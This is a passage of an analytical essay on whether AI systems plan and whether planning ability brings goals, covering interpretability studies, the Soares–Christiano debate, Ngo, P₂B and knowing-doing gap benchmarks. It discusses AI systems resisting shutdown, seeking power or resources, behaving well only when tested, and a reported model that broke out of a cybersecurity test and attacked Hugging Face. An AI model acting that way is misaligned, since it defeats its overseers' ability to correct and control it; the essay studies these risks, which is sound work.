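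Erik Jenner and colleagues found something similar in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search procedure it normally runs with. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on certain squares involved in future moves also impaired the network's choice of its present move unusually severely. Anyone who knew only that the network gives a move without running a search program would take it for a collection of rules of thumb.

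The evidence from Sokoban is even stronger. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search method. They found that it internally represented the routes it would push the boxes along, and when they altered those representations, its behaviour changed to match. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect of a system that compares possible futures. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

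Not every network that could plan does so. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave the rhyming task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, and found that it improvised. When it wrote short programs, it planned some and improvised others, even when the tasks were similar. So it may be a mistake to ask whether a model plans in general, since the answer can differ from one task to the next.

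These experiments cover small networks or short stretches of text. None of them shows how a recent model produces a 200-step plan, which it does partly by writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Planning as a set of learned habits

Some people doubt that even humans plan the way a search program does. In *Social agency*, an essay from January 2023 with additions from 2026, Elias Schmied argues that long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from each other, with no general core behind them. Schmied rejects the common picture in which an intelligent creature's reflexes develop into rules of thumb and then into a general planning ability.

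The main argument is about learning. When someone orders a cake a week ahead, the reward comes much too late for the brain to work out which of the week's many actions led to it, so the person can't have learned to order ahead from the reward. More plausibly, they learned from other people that this is how to get a cake. Similarly, many school-leavers look at colleges because that is what people like them do at that age, not because they have compared the lives they might lead.

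If this is right, people look like planners because cultures have selected for habits that work. Those who followed successful habits gained status, and others copied them. Schmied adds that the theory explains why people are so inflexible about their long-term goals, is simpler because it needs no separate planning process, and fits Schmied's own introspection.

Introspection is weak evidence, since people can't observe most of what their brains do. The argument about delayed rewards is better, but it has exceptions. One reader objected that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would improve without a teacher. Schmied agreed that people can learn alone when feedback comes quickly, but said anything else is too hard to learn that way.

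Another reader described getting a British visa. They had compared the types of visa, estimated the chance of success from earlier applicants' reports, worked backwards from travel dates to a graduation date, and written the application to suit the officials who would assess it. Schmied answered that the reader must have absorbed most of these patterns because they wanted to be a diligent or capable person.

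That may be how the reader acquired the habits, but it doesn't show the reader wasn't planning. Comparing several visas by their chances of success is a comparison of possible futures, wherever the habit came from. A chess player who learned from a teacher to look three moves ahead still looks three moves ahead. Schmied partly accepts this, allowing that people build "some version" of general planning out of social habits. So the theory is mainly about where planning comes from and how unified it is.

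In the 2026 additions, Schmied applies the theory to language models. They pursue coherent goals in complicated programming tasks, try new options and divide tasks into parts. According to the essay, they do this by imitating human planning, after which further training reinforces the habits that work, and at no point did anyone discover a simple core of agency. Several things would follow if this is right:

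- A model's planning should be patchy, and best where its training contained good examples. The failure at the short river crossing fits this, as does Gemma's switching between planning and improvising.
- Planning would be less likely to appear in a model without examples of it in the training data or direct rewards for it.
- Training would shape the planning itself, because the planning is part of the behaviour that trainers reward or correct. There would be less reason to fear a separate planner inside that learns to get around its training.

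The Sokoban network is a counterexample to a strong version of the theory because it learned a form of search without people to imitate. But Sokoban is much like solitaire, with fixed rules and quick feedback, so the network falls under the exception Schmied allows. A better test would be whether a model could learn to plan over weeks or months in an unfamiliar domain, without examples to copy or frequent rewards.

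A few general habits might also amount to a small core. One reader suggested "check the previous reasoning", which helps with almost any goal. A model that has learned to list its options, predict where each leads and check the result can use those habits on problems that nobody in its training data faced. Whether we then call them habits or an algorithm matters little for the claim about planning.

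### When "it plans" is a fair description

We can fairly say that a system planned its answer if it represented where at least one course of action would lead, and if the answer depended on that representation. Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this condition when it writes a line of verse to end in "rabbit", and so does an ordinary route planner. The seven-piece chess table doesn't, although its answers are perfect. The planning claim is therefore true of some answers by some systems, but not in general.

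If the comparison of futures happened earlier, when someone compiled the table or when training adjusted the model, then the compiler or the training process did the planning, not the system that answers. The difference matters in practice because, if the rules of chess changed, the table would keep giving the old moves, while a program that searches could choose suitable moves once it was given the new rules.

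Outsiders can't intervene on the internal activity of most commercial models, so they have to judge from behaviour whether a model is planning. Describing it as planning is reasonable if the problems are too varied for stored answers, the model still succeeds when the names in them are changed, and no simple rule would solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results meet the first two conditions well. They meet the third better in Sokoban than in Blocksworld, even though its Sokoban score is lower, because solving a hard Sokoban level is better evidence of search than correctly restacking 400 blocks.

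The description should also name the task, as in "this model plans when it writes couplets", so that people can predict what the model will do if someone changes the rhyme. Saying only that the model plans suggests that it will handle a ferry timetable or a medical treatment equally well, but the experiments on Gemma show that planning ability can fail to carry over even between two similar programming tasks.

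## Whether planning ability brings wants with it

A model that writes an excellent plan on request may do nothing to get it carried out. Nate Soares argues that it gets harder for a system to plan well without pursuing a goal of its own as tasks get longer, and that a machine that can finish very long projects must also be pursuing something. If he is right, the most useful intelligent systems will be agents in practice, however intelligence is defined.

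### The argument from long tasks

Soares made the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. The models of 2023 were also poor at long projects, such as a large and novel piece of engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares claims that these two observations are more or less the same fact. His reasoning has four steps:

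1. Long tasks in a large and only partly visible world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off toward a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the one it started with. To succeed, it has to get past the obstacle and steer back to the same target, again and again.
3. Reliably bringing about one outcome, from many starting points and despite many obstacles, is what Soares means by wanting it "in the behaviorist sense".
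4. So a system that succeeds at long tasks wants something in this sense.

The second step is demanding. Suppose a construction project meets 50 serious obstacles, and failing to recover from any one of them ruins it. A system that recovers from each obstacle 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its projects, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. One that recovers 99% of the time finishes about 61%. A machine that regularly completed such projects would have to be very persistent.

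The definition leaves open what happens inside the machine. Soares borrows an illustration that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in a conversation with Scott Alexander. A blender may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. If it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the place where the apples were and blended them, and did this in several houses, Yudkowsky would start to think that it had that goal. He thought that GPT-2, an early language model, very probably did nothing like this, and that the Go program AlphaGo did, but only within Go.

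Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree, and Soares says a chess program already has a little of it, because it steers the board toward checkmate however its opponent plays. One commenter objected that the program does nothing if somebody flips the board over. Either it wants to win, and we can't infer anything about real-world behaviour from wanting, or it doesn't, and a machine can make long plans without wanting. The best answer is that a want extends only as far as the obstacles the system can handle. The chess program can handle hostile moves but not an overturned board. A machine that ran a construction project would have to handle strikes, floods and bankrupt suppliers, so its want would extend much further into the real world.

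Soares also points to humans, who keep looking for a good meal after the animal they used to hunt has died out. He thinks it is no accident that evolution produced creatures with such targets. The example shows that wanting is one way to succeed at long tasks. It is weaker evidence that wanting is the only way, because natural selection could only work on creatures that had to act for themselves.

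He also makes two claims with less argument. The first is that the target a system acquires may differ from the one its trainers had in mind, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants. The second is that a machine that is good at removing obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

A later review, published beneath the post, called the main point correct but obvious. Investors who complain that AI can't run a company by itself and safety researchers who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals are responding to the same limitation, so progress for the investors is bad news for the researchers. But the reviewer listed three ways a capable system might still be safe. It might want to act with integrity strongly enough to outweigh its other aims. Its wants might not extend to new situations in a way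 that made treachery attractive. Or people might keep humans in the loop and decline to build systems that finish long tasks alone.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected the inference that a system has wants because it can do long tasks. A system might reliably tell people which action would produce the most X, but Christiano thought it unclear that it would want X, or anything else, in the sense that matters for arguments about risk. If the same system answers equally well when asked about Y, it may simply have good general methods for working out what leads to what.

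If the same system gives excellent advice both to a town council that wants a bypass and to residents who oppose it, its skill is not tied to either outcome, and the person asking the question chooses the goal.

Christiano also accused Soares of sliding between two meanings of "want". Language models in scaffolds could already steer around obstacles in 2023. Someone who asked for X and mentioned a difficulty got a suggestion for dealing with it, and a model connected to the right tools would often achieve X. If that counts as wanting, then it is hard to see what Soares meant by saying that those models didn't want much. Such a want is also easy to control, because a different prompt produces a different one. Arguments that AI is dangerous rely on wants that people can neither control nor test for. Christiano's complaint was about the following inference:

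- If an AI completes a long task, the overall system by definition wanted to complete it.
- If an AI wants something, it will undermine tests and safety measures.

The first statement is true if "wants" means only that the system steers toward the outcome. The second is plausible only if "wants" means something stronger, such as caring about the outcome whatever the user says. An argument that combines the two statements therefore uses "wants" in two different senses.

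He thought that Soares should also treat the models' progress as evidence. AI systems were completing longer and longer tasks, and the predicted wants had not appeared. He asked for an example of a task that no system could do until it wanted things. He thought foreshadowing was a poor example, because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add the hints. He suspected that Soares would name something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster.

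Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that gets high reward in many situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. On this view, the wants come from training and grow with general competence, and the length of the task does not matter much.

This expectation limits what his own test can show. Consider three systems that all give good advice about X:

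| System | Asked about Y | If obeying stops being rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Has no goal of its own | Helps equally well | Helps as before |
| Wants X | Helps less well, unless it is pretending | Pursues X |
| Wants reward | Helps equally well | Pursues reward some other way |

Good advice about both X and Y is strong evidence against the middle row, at least for a system that isn't pretending. It does not distinguish the first row from the last, because a system that wants reward also has reason to be helpful as long as helpfulness earns reward. Retargetability therefore shows that the user controls what a system works on, but the system may still be obeying in order to get something else it wants.

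Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who mostly agreed with Soares, defended a more modest version of the argument. He considered wanting a spectrum and thought that a language model with the right prompt and scaffold was already some way along it. He thought a system whose wants the user could choose would be very safe, but would still want things. He pointed out that the title of Soares's post mentions wanting, not hidden and uncontrollable wanting. He saw whether people can see and control an AI's wants as a separate question to address next. He agreed that prospects would be fairly good if models' written reasoning remained a faithful record of their thinking up to human level and beyond.

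Kokotajlo's version is easier to defend because he claims much less. He claims that a system which finishes long tasks steers toward an outcome, and leaves open who chose the outcome and whether they can change it. Soares's remark about shutdown requires a stronger claim. If someone tells a machine to build a warehouse and to stop when asked, a request to stop is part of its instructions rather than an obstacle to them. One commenter answered on Soares's behalf that a system able to overcome obstacles in the real world could also overcome the restrictions people place on it. It probably could, but Christiano had asked what it would be disposed to do.

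### Plans too large to write down

Another commenter replied to Christiano by quoting an earlier comment from Soares. Soares had argued that nobody can get a hard task done by asking an adviser for a complete plan, because the world is too large and chaotic for the plan to fit on paper.

Soares's example is a biologist whose next experiment depends on the result of the last one. Suppose there are twelve experiments, each with ten possible results. A complete plan has to cover $10^{12}$ sequences of results, while a biologist who carries out the experiments has to think about only twelve results. Whoever writes the plan would also have to interpret surprising results that never occur and invent new theories to explain them. In Soares's terms, a reasoner is a way of compressing plans, because "do some science and digest the actual results" replaces the whole tree of possibilities.

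He concluded that an adviser faced with such a task can give only four kinds of answer:

- It has found no plan.
- It has run out of memory or time.
- Here is a plan that involves running another reasoner as events unfold.
- Keep sending observations, and ask only for the next action.

An adviser that gives either of the first two answers is useless. If it recommends another reasoner, people have to make that reasoner safe. If it asks for a stream of observations, people would be taking actions they couldn't understand, so Soares thought that calling it an "oracle", meaning a system that only answers questions, would only give false comfort. He allowed for exceptions. For example, an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

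The argument is right about plans that list every contingency, but a plan can also be a short rule, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Commenters debated how far such rules could go in chess, and whether a superhuman adviser could write a book that would let a beginner beat a strong player. Rules such as "capture toward the center" apply to many positions. A casual player replied that these rules are not enough, because a player still has to work through variations and judge the positions they lead to. A book can save its reader a lot of thinking, but in a task as complicated as chess, someone or something still has to keep reasoning throughout.

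The remaining disagreement is about the fourth kind of answer, where the system is asked for the next action each time something new happens. Christiano's supporters thought that asking many times should not differ much from asking once. A traveller who consults the route planner again after every wrong turn will reach the airport, and the planner is no more of an agent on the tenth request than on the first. Soares's argument shows that the reasoning has to continue until the task is finished, but not that the reasoner cares whether it gets finished.

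Training might still put the goal into the reasoner. If developers reward a model for how six-month projects turn out, it may well learn to aim at long-term outcomes. One commenter therefore proposed that a person instead review each hour of the model's work and rate how good the actions look for the long-term objective. A model trained this way seems more likely to aim at impressing the rater than at the outcome six months away. It would also get far more feedback, since a six-month project has one final result but about a thousand working hours to rate. But a rater may mark down a brilliant move because it looks like a mistake. The commenter accepted that such a model might perform worse, perhaps much worse, and considered the size of the loss an open question.

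### Where the goal is

Suppose a company uses this method to build a warehouse. Every hour, a scaffold sends a model the latest news, queries it for the action that would best advance the project, and carries out the answer. When the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the system finds another. To an outside observer, something seems to want a warehouse, and a tester can identify it by changing one part of the system at a time.

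| Change | If the goal is only in the prompt | If the model itself wants the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt now asks how to sell the site | The system sells the site | The answers still favour building |
| A different model answers the same prompt | Building continues | Building may stop or change direction |
| The scaffold stops asking | Everything stops | The model tries to continue, if it has any means |

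In the middle column, the scaffold stores the goal and the model supplies the planning skill. Neither part would get the warehouse built alone, so only the whole system wants it in the behaviourist sense. Soares's conclusion is therefore true of the whole system, and Christiano's reply of the model.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that the scaffolded systems of 2023 fitted this description. People had designed the prompts and the loop, understood why they worked and could read the intermediate goals in the text the model wrote. Nobody understood the model itself, but it didn't need any long-term aim. He compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term and keeps assigning new work. He thought it at least plausible that this would remain true of more capable systems.

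Someone objected to a similar comparison with corporations, arguing that employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, so people at every level want something. The reply was that these wants can be short-term. An employee who wants a good review on Friday can contribute to a ten-year strategy without caring about it, and is unlikely to fight for it if the company drops it. How far ahead a want extends may matter more for safety than whether it exists.

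Greenblatt said his description would fail if most of a system's power came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from a design that people understood, because the goals might then no longer be only where the designers had put them. A reader replied that this was quite likely to happen, because anyone willing to train their own agent this way would gain visible advantages and others would copy them. The two largely agreed in principle but disagreed about which systems people would build.

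### Whether training has to select for agency

In a 2020 report on AI safety, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that agency does not simply emerge from high intelligence. He regarded agency as the six capabilities in his profile of agents, and thought they would develop only if training selected for them. He could imagine language models improving until they answered questions that no human could, without acquiring any of the six.

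Ngo gave as one piece of evidence Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard, such as arithmetic, are often easy to build into machines, while skills people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard to build. The ability to do scientific research may similarly turn out to be easier to build than desire, which is deeply rooted in human nature. Ngo suggested that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us because evolution selected our ancestors for using what they understood. He also compared question-answering models to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without being particularly goal-directed.

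Moravec's paradox is only suggestive here. It is a reason to distrust human intuitions about what is easy for machines, but it doesn't show which abilities will develop separately. The comparison with vision is better, though vision doesn't require planning.

Ngo gave several reasons why developers might produce agents anyway. Humans became generally intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment. If developers train AI in complex simulated worlds, or through long conversations, systems that think about the distant effects of their actions will tend to do better. Competition between systems would strengthen this tendency, although in humans it also helped produce altruism. Customers would pay more for agents, because a system that aims to help its users understand the world is more useful than one that merely answers accurately. A system that could modify itself would have reason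 to become more agentic, since that would help it reach its goals.

These points are consistent with Ngo's main claim that agency needs selection, because they are reasons to expect selection. Together, the claim and the points imply that a system's training is better evidence about its wants than its score on planning questions. A model that learned to plan from text and a model that developers rewarded for finishing projects might write equally good plans, but Ngo's argument gives much more reason to worry about the second.

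Even a goal that training has selected may be narrower than it sounds. In the discussion of his report, Ngo imagined an AI that can only think and gets a reward for each maths problem it solves. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means available, or only by thinking, and the reward would be the same. He added that a person who wants to put a cup on a table, and finds that this would somehow require world peace, just gives up on the cup. Soares's argument concerns systems that don't give up, and training on long tasks would presumably discourage giving up. It is uncertain how far that persistence would extend beyond the situations in training.

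By 2022, Ngo put more weight on the link between intelligence and danger. In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he agreed with Yudkowsky that working out intermediate steps toward a goal is central to general intelligence. Developers want an AI to reason this way about everything except people, whom it should not manipulate to reach its goals. Ngo thought this exception would become less natural as the ability grew. But he doubted that intelligence and danger were tightly linked in systems only somewhat better than humans. Evolution made people relatively good at gathering resources, expanding into new areas and fighting, and relatively bad at mathematics. Machines might therefore overtake people at research well before they overtake them at seeking power.

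This doubt concerns a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, points out the implicit premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without also enabling it to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer says the book barely argues for this, although its case depends on there being no such thing as a superintelligent system that just answers questions honestly. Soares's earlier post comes closest to the missing argument, but it establishes the premise only for systems that carry out long tasks themselves.

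### Better planning as an aim

Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo connect planning and wants differently in *P₂B* (2021). The name stands for "Plan to P₂B Better", a deliberately circular way of saying that most good plans include steps toward making better plans. For example, a person who looks up from their phone to find the door has taken such a step, because they will then know better where to reach for the handle.

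Earlier writers listed aims that are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving oneself and keeping one's goals unchanged. Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that these are all ways to get more or better planning toward the goal one already has. Staying in existence preserves a planner that has the goal, resources give that planner better options, and protecting the goal from change keeps future planning directed at it.

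A small calculation shows when this pays. Suppose a job has 100 parts and a system completes 5 a day, so that it needs 20 days. If it first spends 4 days learning a method that lets it complete 10 a day, it finishes in 14. For a job with only 30 parts, the learning makes things slower, taking 7 days instead of 6. The break-even point is 40 parts. Improving one's planning is therefore useful for almost any large goal, but not for every small one, and a system that only ever had small goals would have little reason to do it. (A system that did nothing except improve its planning would never finish anything, so Kumar and Kokotajlo say that a planner should act directly whenever an action clearly leads to the goal.)

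The argument presupposes a goal. A reply beneath the post acknowledges that a goal, or something that plays the role of one, is part of the definition of "planner". Kumar and Kokotajlo also define planning to include carrying out the plan. By their definition, every planner is something close to an agent, so the argument can explain what agents tend to do but can't show that a system which answers planning questions is an agent.

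One objection in the comments was that the best possible policy could be a table that lists an action for every situation. Such a table can't get better at planning, yet optimal policies tend to seek power and stay in operation, so better planning can't be what those aims have in common. The reply was that anything that acts like a planner counts as one, including the table. This makes the theory consistent, but the definition is then so broad that it would also count the shuttle that reads its turns from a list as a planner.

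Someone who asks a question-answering model how to win an election may get a plan that begins with raising money and learning more about the voters. The plan contains the useful aims that Kumar and Kokotajlo describe, and it could be dangerous if misused, but the goal those aims serve belongs to the person who asked.

Training is a more direct way that a planning system could acquire goals nobody chose. Kumar and Kokotajlo cite Ngo's suggestion that learning, survival and power are useful in so many environments that trained systems may come to pursue them for their own sake. Similarly, people who start earning money for some other purpose can end up wanting money for itself. This could happen even if the model has no goal at the start, but only if gaining resources or staying in operation leads to reward during training.

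### Predictions and recent models

By late 2026, leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They run into failed tests, missing files and misleading error messages along the way, and return to the task afterwards. In Soares's sense, the model and scaffold together want the task finished while working on it. His correlation has held up, at least in the modest form that Kokotajlo defended.

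Christiano's prediction has also held up in many ordinary uses, where the same model writes software for one customer and plans a holiday for the next. Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests are a more controlled example, although they weren't designed for this purpose. Each problem came with its own goal, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of them. A planner that pursued only one particular arrangement of blocks or boxes could not have done that. But the goals were harmless and the problems fairly short, so the result is little evidence of what a model would do if someone reversed its goal halfway through a week's work.

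No widely used model can be retargeted without limit. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they intend the refusals to hold whatever the user types. A model that declines to help with a weapon therefore has something like a standing aim that the prompt did not supply. Its developers put that aim there on purpose, but it still shows that training can instil preferences that a new prompt does not remove. Christiano's point that a different prompt gives a different want does not hold for everything that training can produce.

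Goals that neither users nor developers intended are harder to identify. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Pick Your Poison* discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the attack was meant to help the model do well on the test, the model was pursuing a goal it had been given and ignoring the limits around it, much as Soares feared. If the attack didn't help with the test, it would be evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

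The 2023 forecasts do not settle the matter, because the important part was too vague to check. One sceptic of Soares's argument gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The sceptic was 85% confident that, if so, the AI could still be about as tool-like as GPT-4. Others replied that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", the point on which the two sides disagreed.

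A better test would distinguish means from ends, as moving the cheese does for a mouse. Suppose testers give a model 100 long tasks in which wider access to the computer system would help, and 100 in which it would not. If the model tries to gain access in 30 of the first group and none of the second, it is probably treating access as a means to the goals in its prompts. If it tries in 30 of each, something other than those goals is causing the attempts. The testers could then replace the goal partway through each task and see whether the model's work follows the new one. They would also have to hide that it was a test, since a model that wanted reward or to avoid correction would have a reason to behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested.

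## Whether knowing what to do is enough for doing it

The sufficiency claim is that a system competent in a domain will also act to reach goals there. The route planner is a counterexample, but a trivial one, because it has neither the means to drive nor an instruction to do so. A defender can narrow the claim to systems that have a goal, the means to act and every ability the task requires. If such a system still fails to act on what it can correctly state, which researchers call a knowing-doing gap, then goal-directed action takes more than competence.

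### Intellect and action in people

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A thirsty person can use reason to find a well, but without the thirst they would have no motive to walk there. No medical case could prove this, because it is a claim about the nature of motives, but neurologists have since described people who can work out what to do and still don't do it.

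Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) studied three patients with frontal lobe damage who scored normally or better on standard intelligence tests. They sent the patients to a shopping street with some simple rules and a short list of easy errands, such as buying a loaf of bread and finding out a few facts. The patients worked less efficiently and broke more rules than healthy people did. They seemed to have trouble organising several easy tasks when nobody was prompting them.

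Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois (2001) reviewed a rarer condition that can follow damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing, and some report that their minds are empty. If someone asks them a question or sets them a task, they respond, often well, because their intellect is largely intact. A question-answering model behaves in much the same way, although it never had the ability to act unprompted that these patients have lost.

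The psychologist John Duncan's research supports the other side. In a 1996 study, Duncan and colleagues had people read out letters from one of two columns. A symbol partway through showed which column to read next. Some people ignored the symbol, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. This "goal neglect" was common among people with low general intelligence and rare among those who scored above average. Duncan's group had also found that some patients with frontal lobe damage who scored high on a conventional intelligence test did much worse on unfamiliar puzzles. Shallice and Burgess's patients may therefore have lost some intelligence despite their normal scores.

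If Duncan is right, keeping to a goal depends partly on intelligence, and we should expect more capable models to neglect their goals less. His view doesn't explain Laplane and Dubois's patients, who can often solve a problem but don't start on one without being prompted.

### Measuring unused ability

A model that stacks blocks badly may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it as

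$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the best average result that is possible at the model's own level of ability. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, a model with this one's measuring skill could average 18 cm, and the model in fact averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is

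$$\frac{17-15}{18-15} \approx 0.67.$$

A less capable model that averages 17 cm scores 1 if that is the best average it could achieve. The score therefore measures how fully a model uses its ability, however limited that ability is.

In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could learn their heights only from inaccurate measurements. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement had a typical error of 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements would have a typical error of only 0.2 cm. To estimate $R^*$, the researchers had each model estimate the height of one block as its only task, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors like these to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that looked tallest.

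In another puzzle, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, it was given the heights and only had to name an arrangement. In a second, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, it had to measure the blocks as well.

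Everitt and colleagues tested models available in March and April 2025, excluding those that reason at length before answering. On the two tasks that involved measuring, every model fell short of full goal-directedness, though the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step toward building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a suboptimal arrangement without taking them.

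A model's ability at the parts of a task poorly predicted how well it did the whole task. GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when it only had to follow them, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers. The length of the text it had to keep track of did not explain such drops. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on every task, and in a similar order when tested on whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. The goal-directedness score therefore seems to measure something fairly stable about a model.

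The estimate of what a model could have done is the weak point, because it assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. In three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint before all the models reliably recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing a trained aim of finishing quickly, much as an animal saves energy while foraging.

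### Correct reasoning, then a different choice

Sometimes a model works out the right action in writing and then takes another one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game in which buttons give random rewards and some buttons give more on average than others. (The lead author is Thomas Schmied, not the Elias Schmied who wrote about planning as a set of learned habits.) To get the most reward in 50 presses, a player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying the others.

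A standard method gives each button a score: its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when it identified the right button, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. More often it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, in 58% of cases according to the paper's main analysis and 64% according to its introduction.

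When the model had to try every button at the start, it did much better and almost matched the standard method. It could use information but was bad at gathering it. Training a smaller version of the model with rewards for its results in the game made it try more of the buttons, and an extra reward for pressing untried ones raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in small models that search scientific papers. Such a model may correctly conclude that the answer is probably in another section, then repeat the search that just failed. To fix this, the researchers had the model draft a plan before it started, and trained it with separate rewards for the draft and for the work that followed. This improved their smallest model by an average of 5.5% on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of steps taken.

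In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's picture of its situation relates to its next move. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid with walls to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model received a complete map at every step. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction but chose that direction anyway.

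A larger analysis points the same way as these three cases, which are too few to show how common this is. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to name a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move came with a change in whether a report about the grid was correct. In 161 of the changes, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, all six of its reports about the current situation stayed correct.

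The reasoning text had much more influence. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the right move. If the model had until then given less than a 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested move. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases.

The paper's headline measure is less convincing. It defines the belief-action gap as the value that a model loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs:

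$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}[g(a)],$$

where $a$ is the chosen move, $a'$ ranges over the possible moves, and $g$ is how much the model values the result. If the model thinks there is an 80% chance that going right leads to something worth 1, and otherwise to nothing, and going up is certain to lead to something worth 0.5, then going up loses 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The measured gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But nobody can observe the model's values, so the researchers inferred them from its moves. Before reasoning, the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of moves in new situations, and after reasoning 45%. Guessing among four directions would get 25%.

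### Correct facts, then a wrong action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a far larger test with recent models in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, grid worlds, cooking games, customer service and other settings. For each situation, they asked a system to choose the next action from a list and to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The system answered each question without seeing its other answers. They tested 17 fast systems that choose an option without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1, which reasons first.

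GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 88.4% of the situations and answered every factual question correctly in 94.3%. If knowing the facts made no difference to its choices, it would also have answered every factual question correctly in about 94.3% of the situations where it chose wrongly. The actual figure was 85%, which suggests that knowing the facts helped. The table shows the results per 1,000 situations.

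| GPT-6.1's factual answers | Right action | Wrong action | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 844 | 99 | 10.5% |
| At least one wrong | 40 | 17 | About 30% |

If GPT-6.1's errors were unrelated to whether it knew the facts, about 94% of them would be in the top row. Only 85% are, and getting a fact wrong almost tripled the error rate. Knowing the facts helped the model act well but did not guarantee the right action.

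The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Li and colleagues found that the more accurate a system is, the larger the share of its errors made despite having the facts right, and they call this failure characteristic of strong systems. But strong systems also get facts wrong in far fewer situations, so that share would tend to rise even if they became better at acting on what they know.

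Some of the actions marked as errors were good moves. In the simulated worlds, Li and colleagues could calculate exactly which actions were best, and they found that the answer key sometimes listed only some of them. When GPT-6.1 got all the facts right but its action was marked wrong, the action was one of the best in 34% of cases in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking games. In customer service, most of its errors were due to caution, where it replied to the customer or looked something up again when the answer key required it to make a change.

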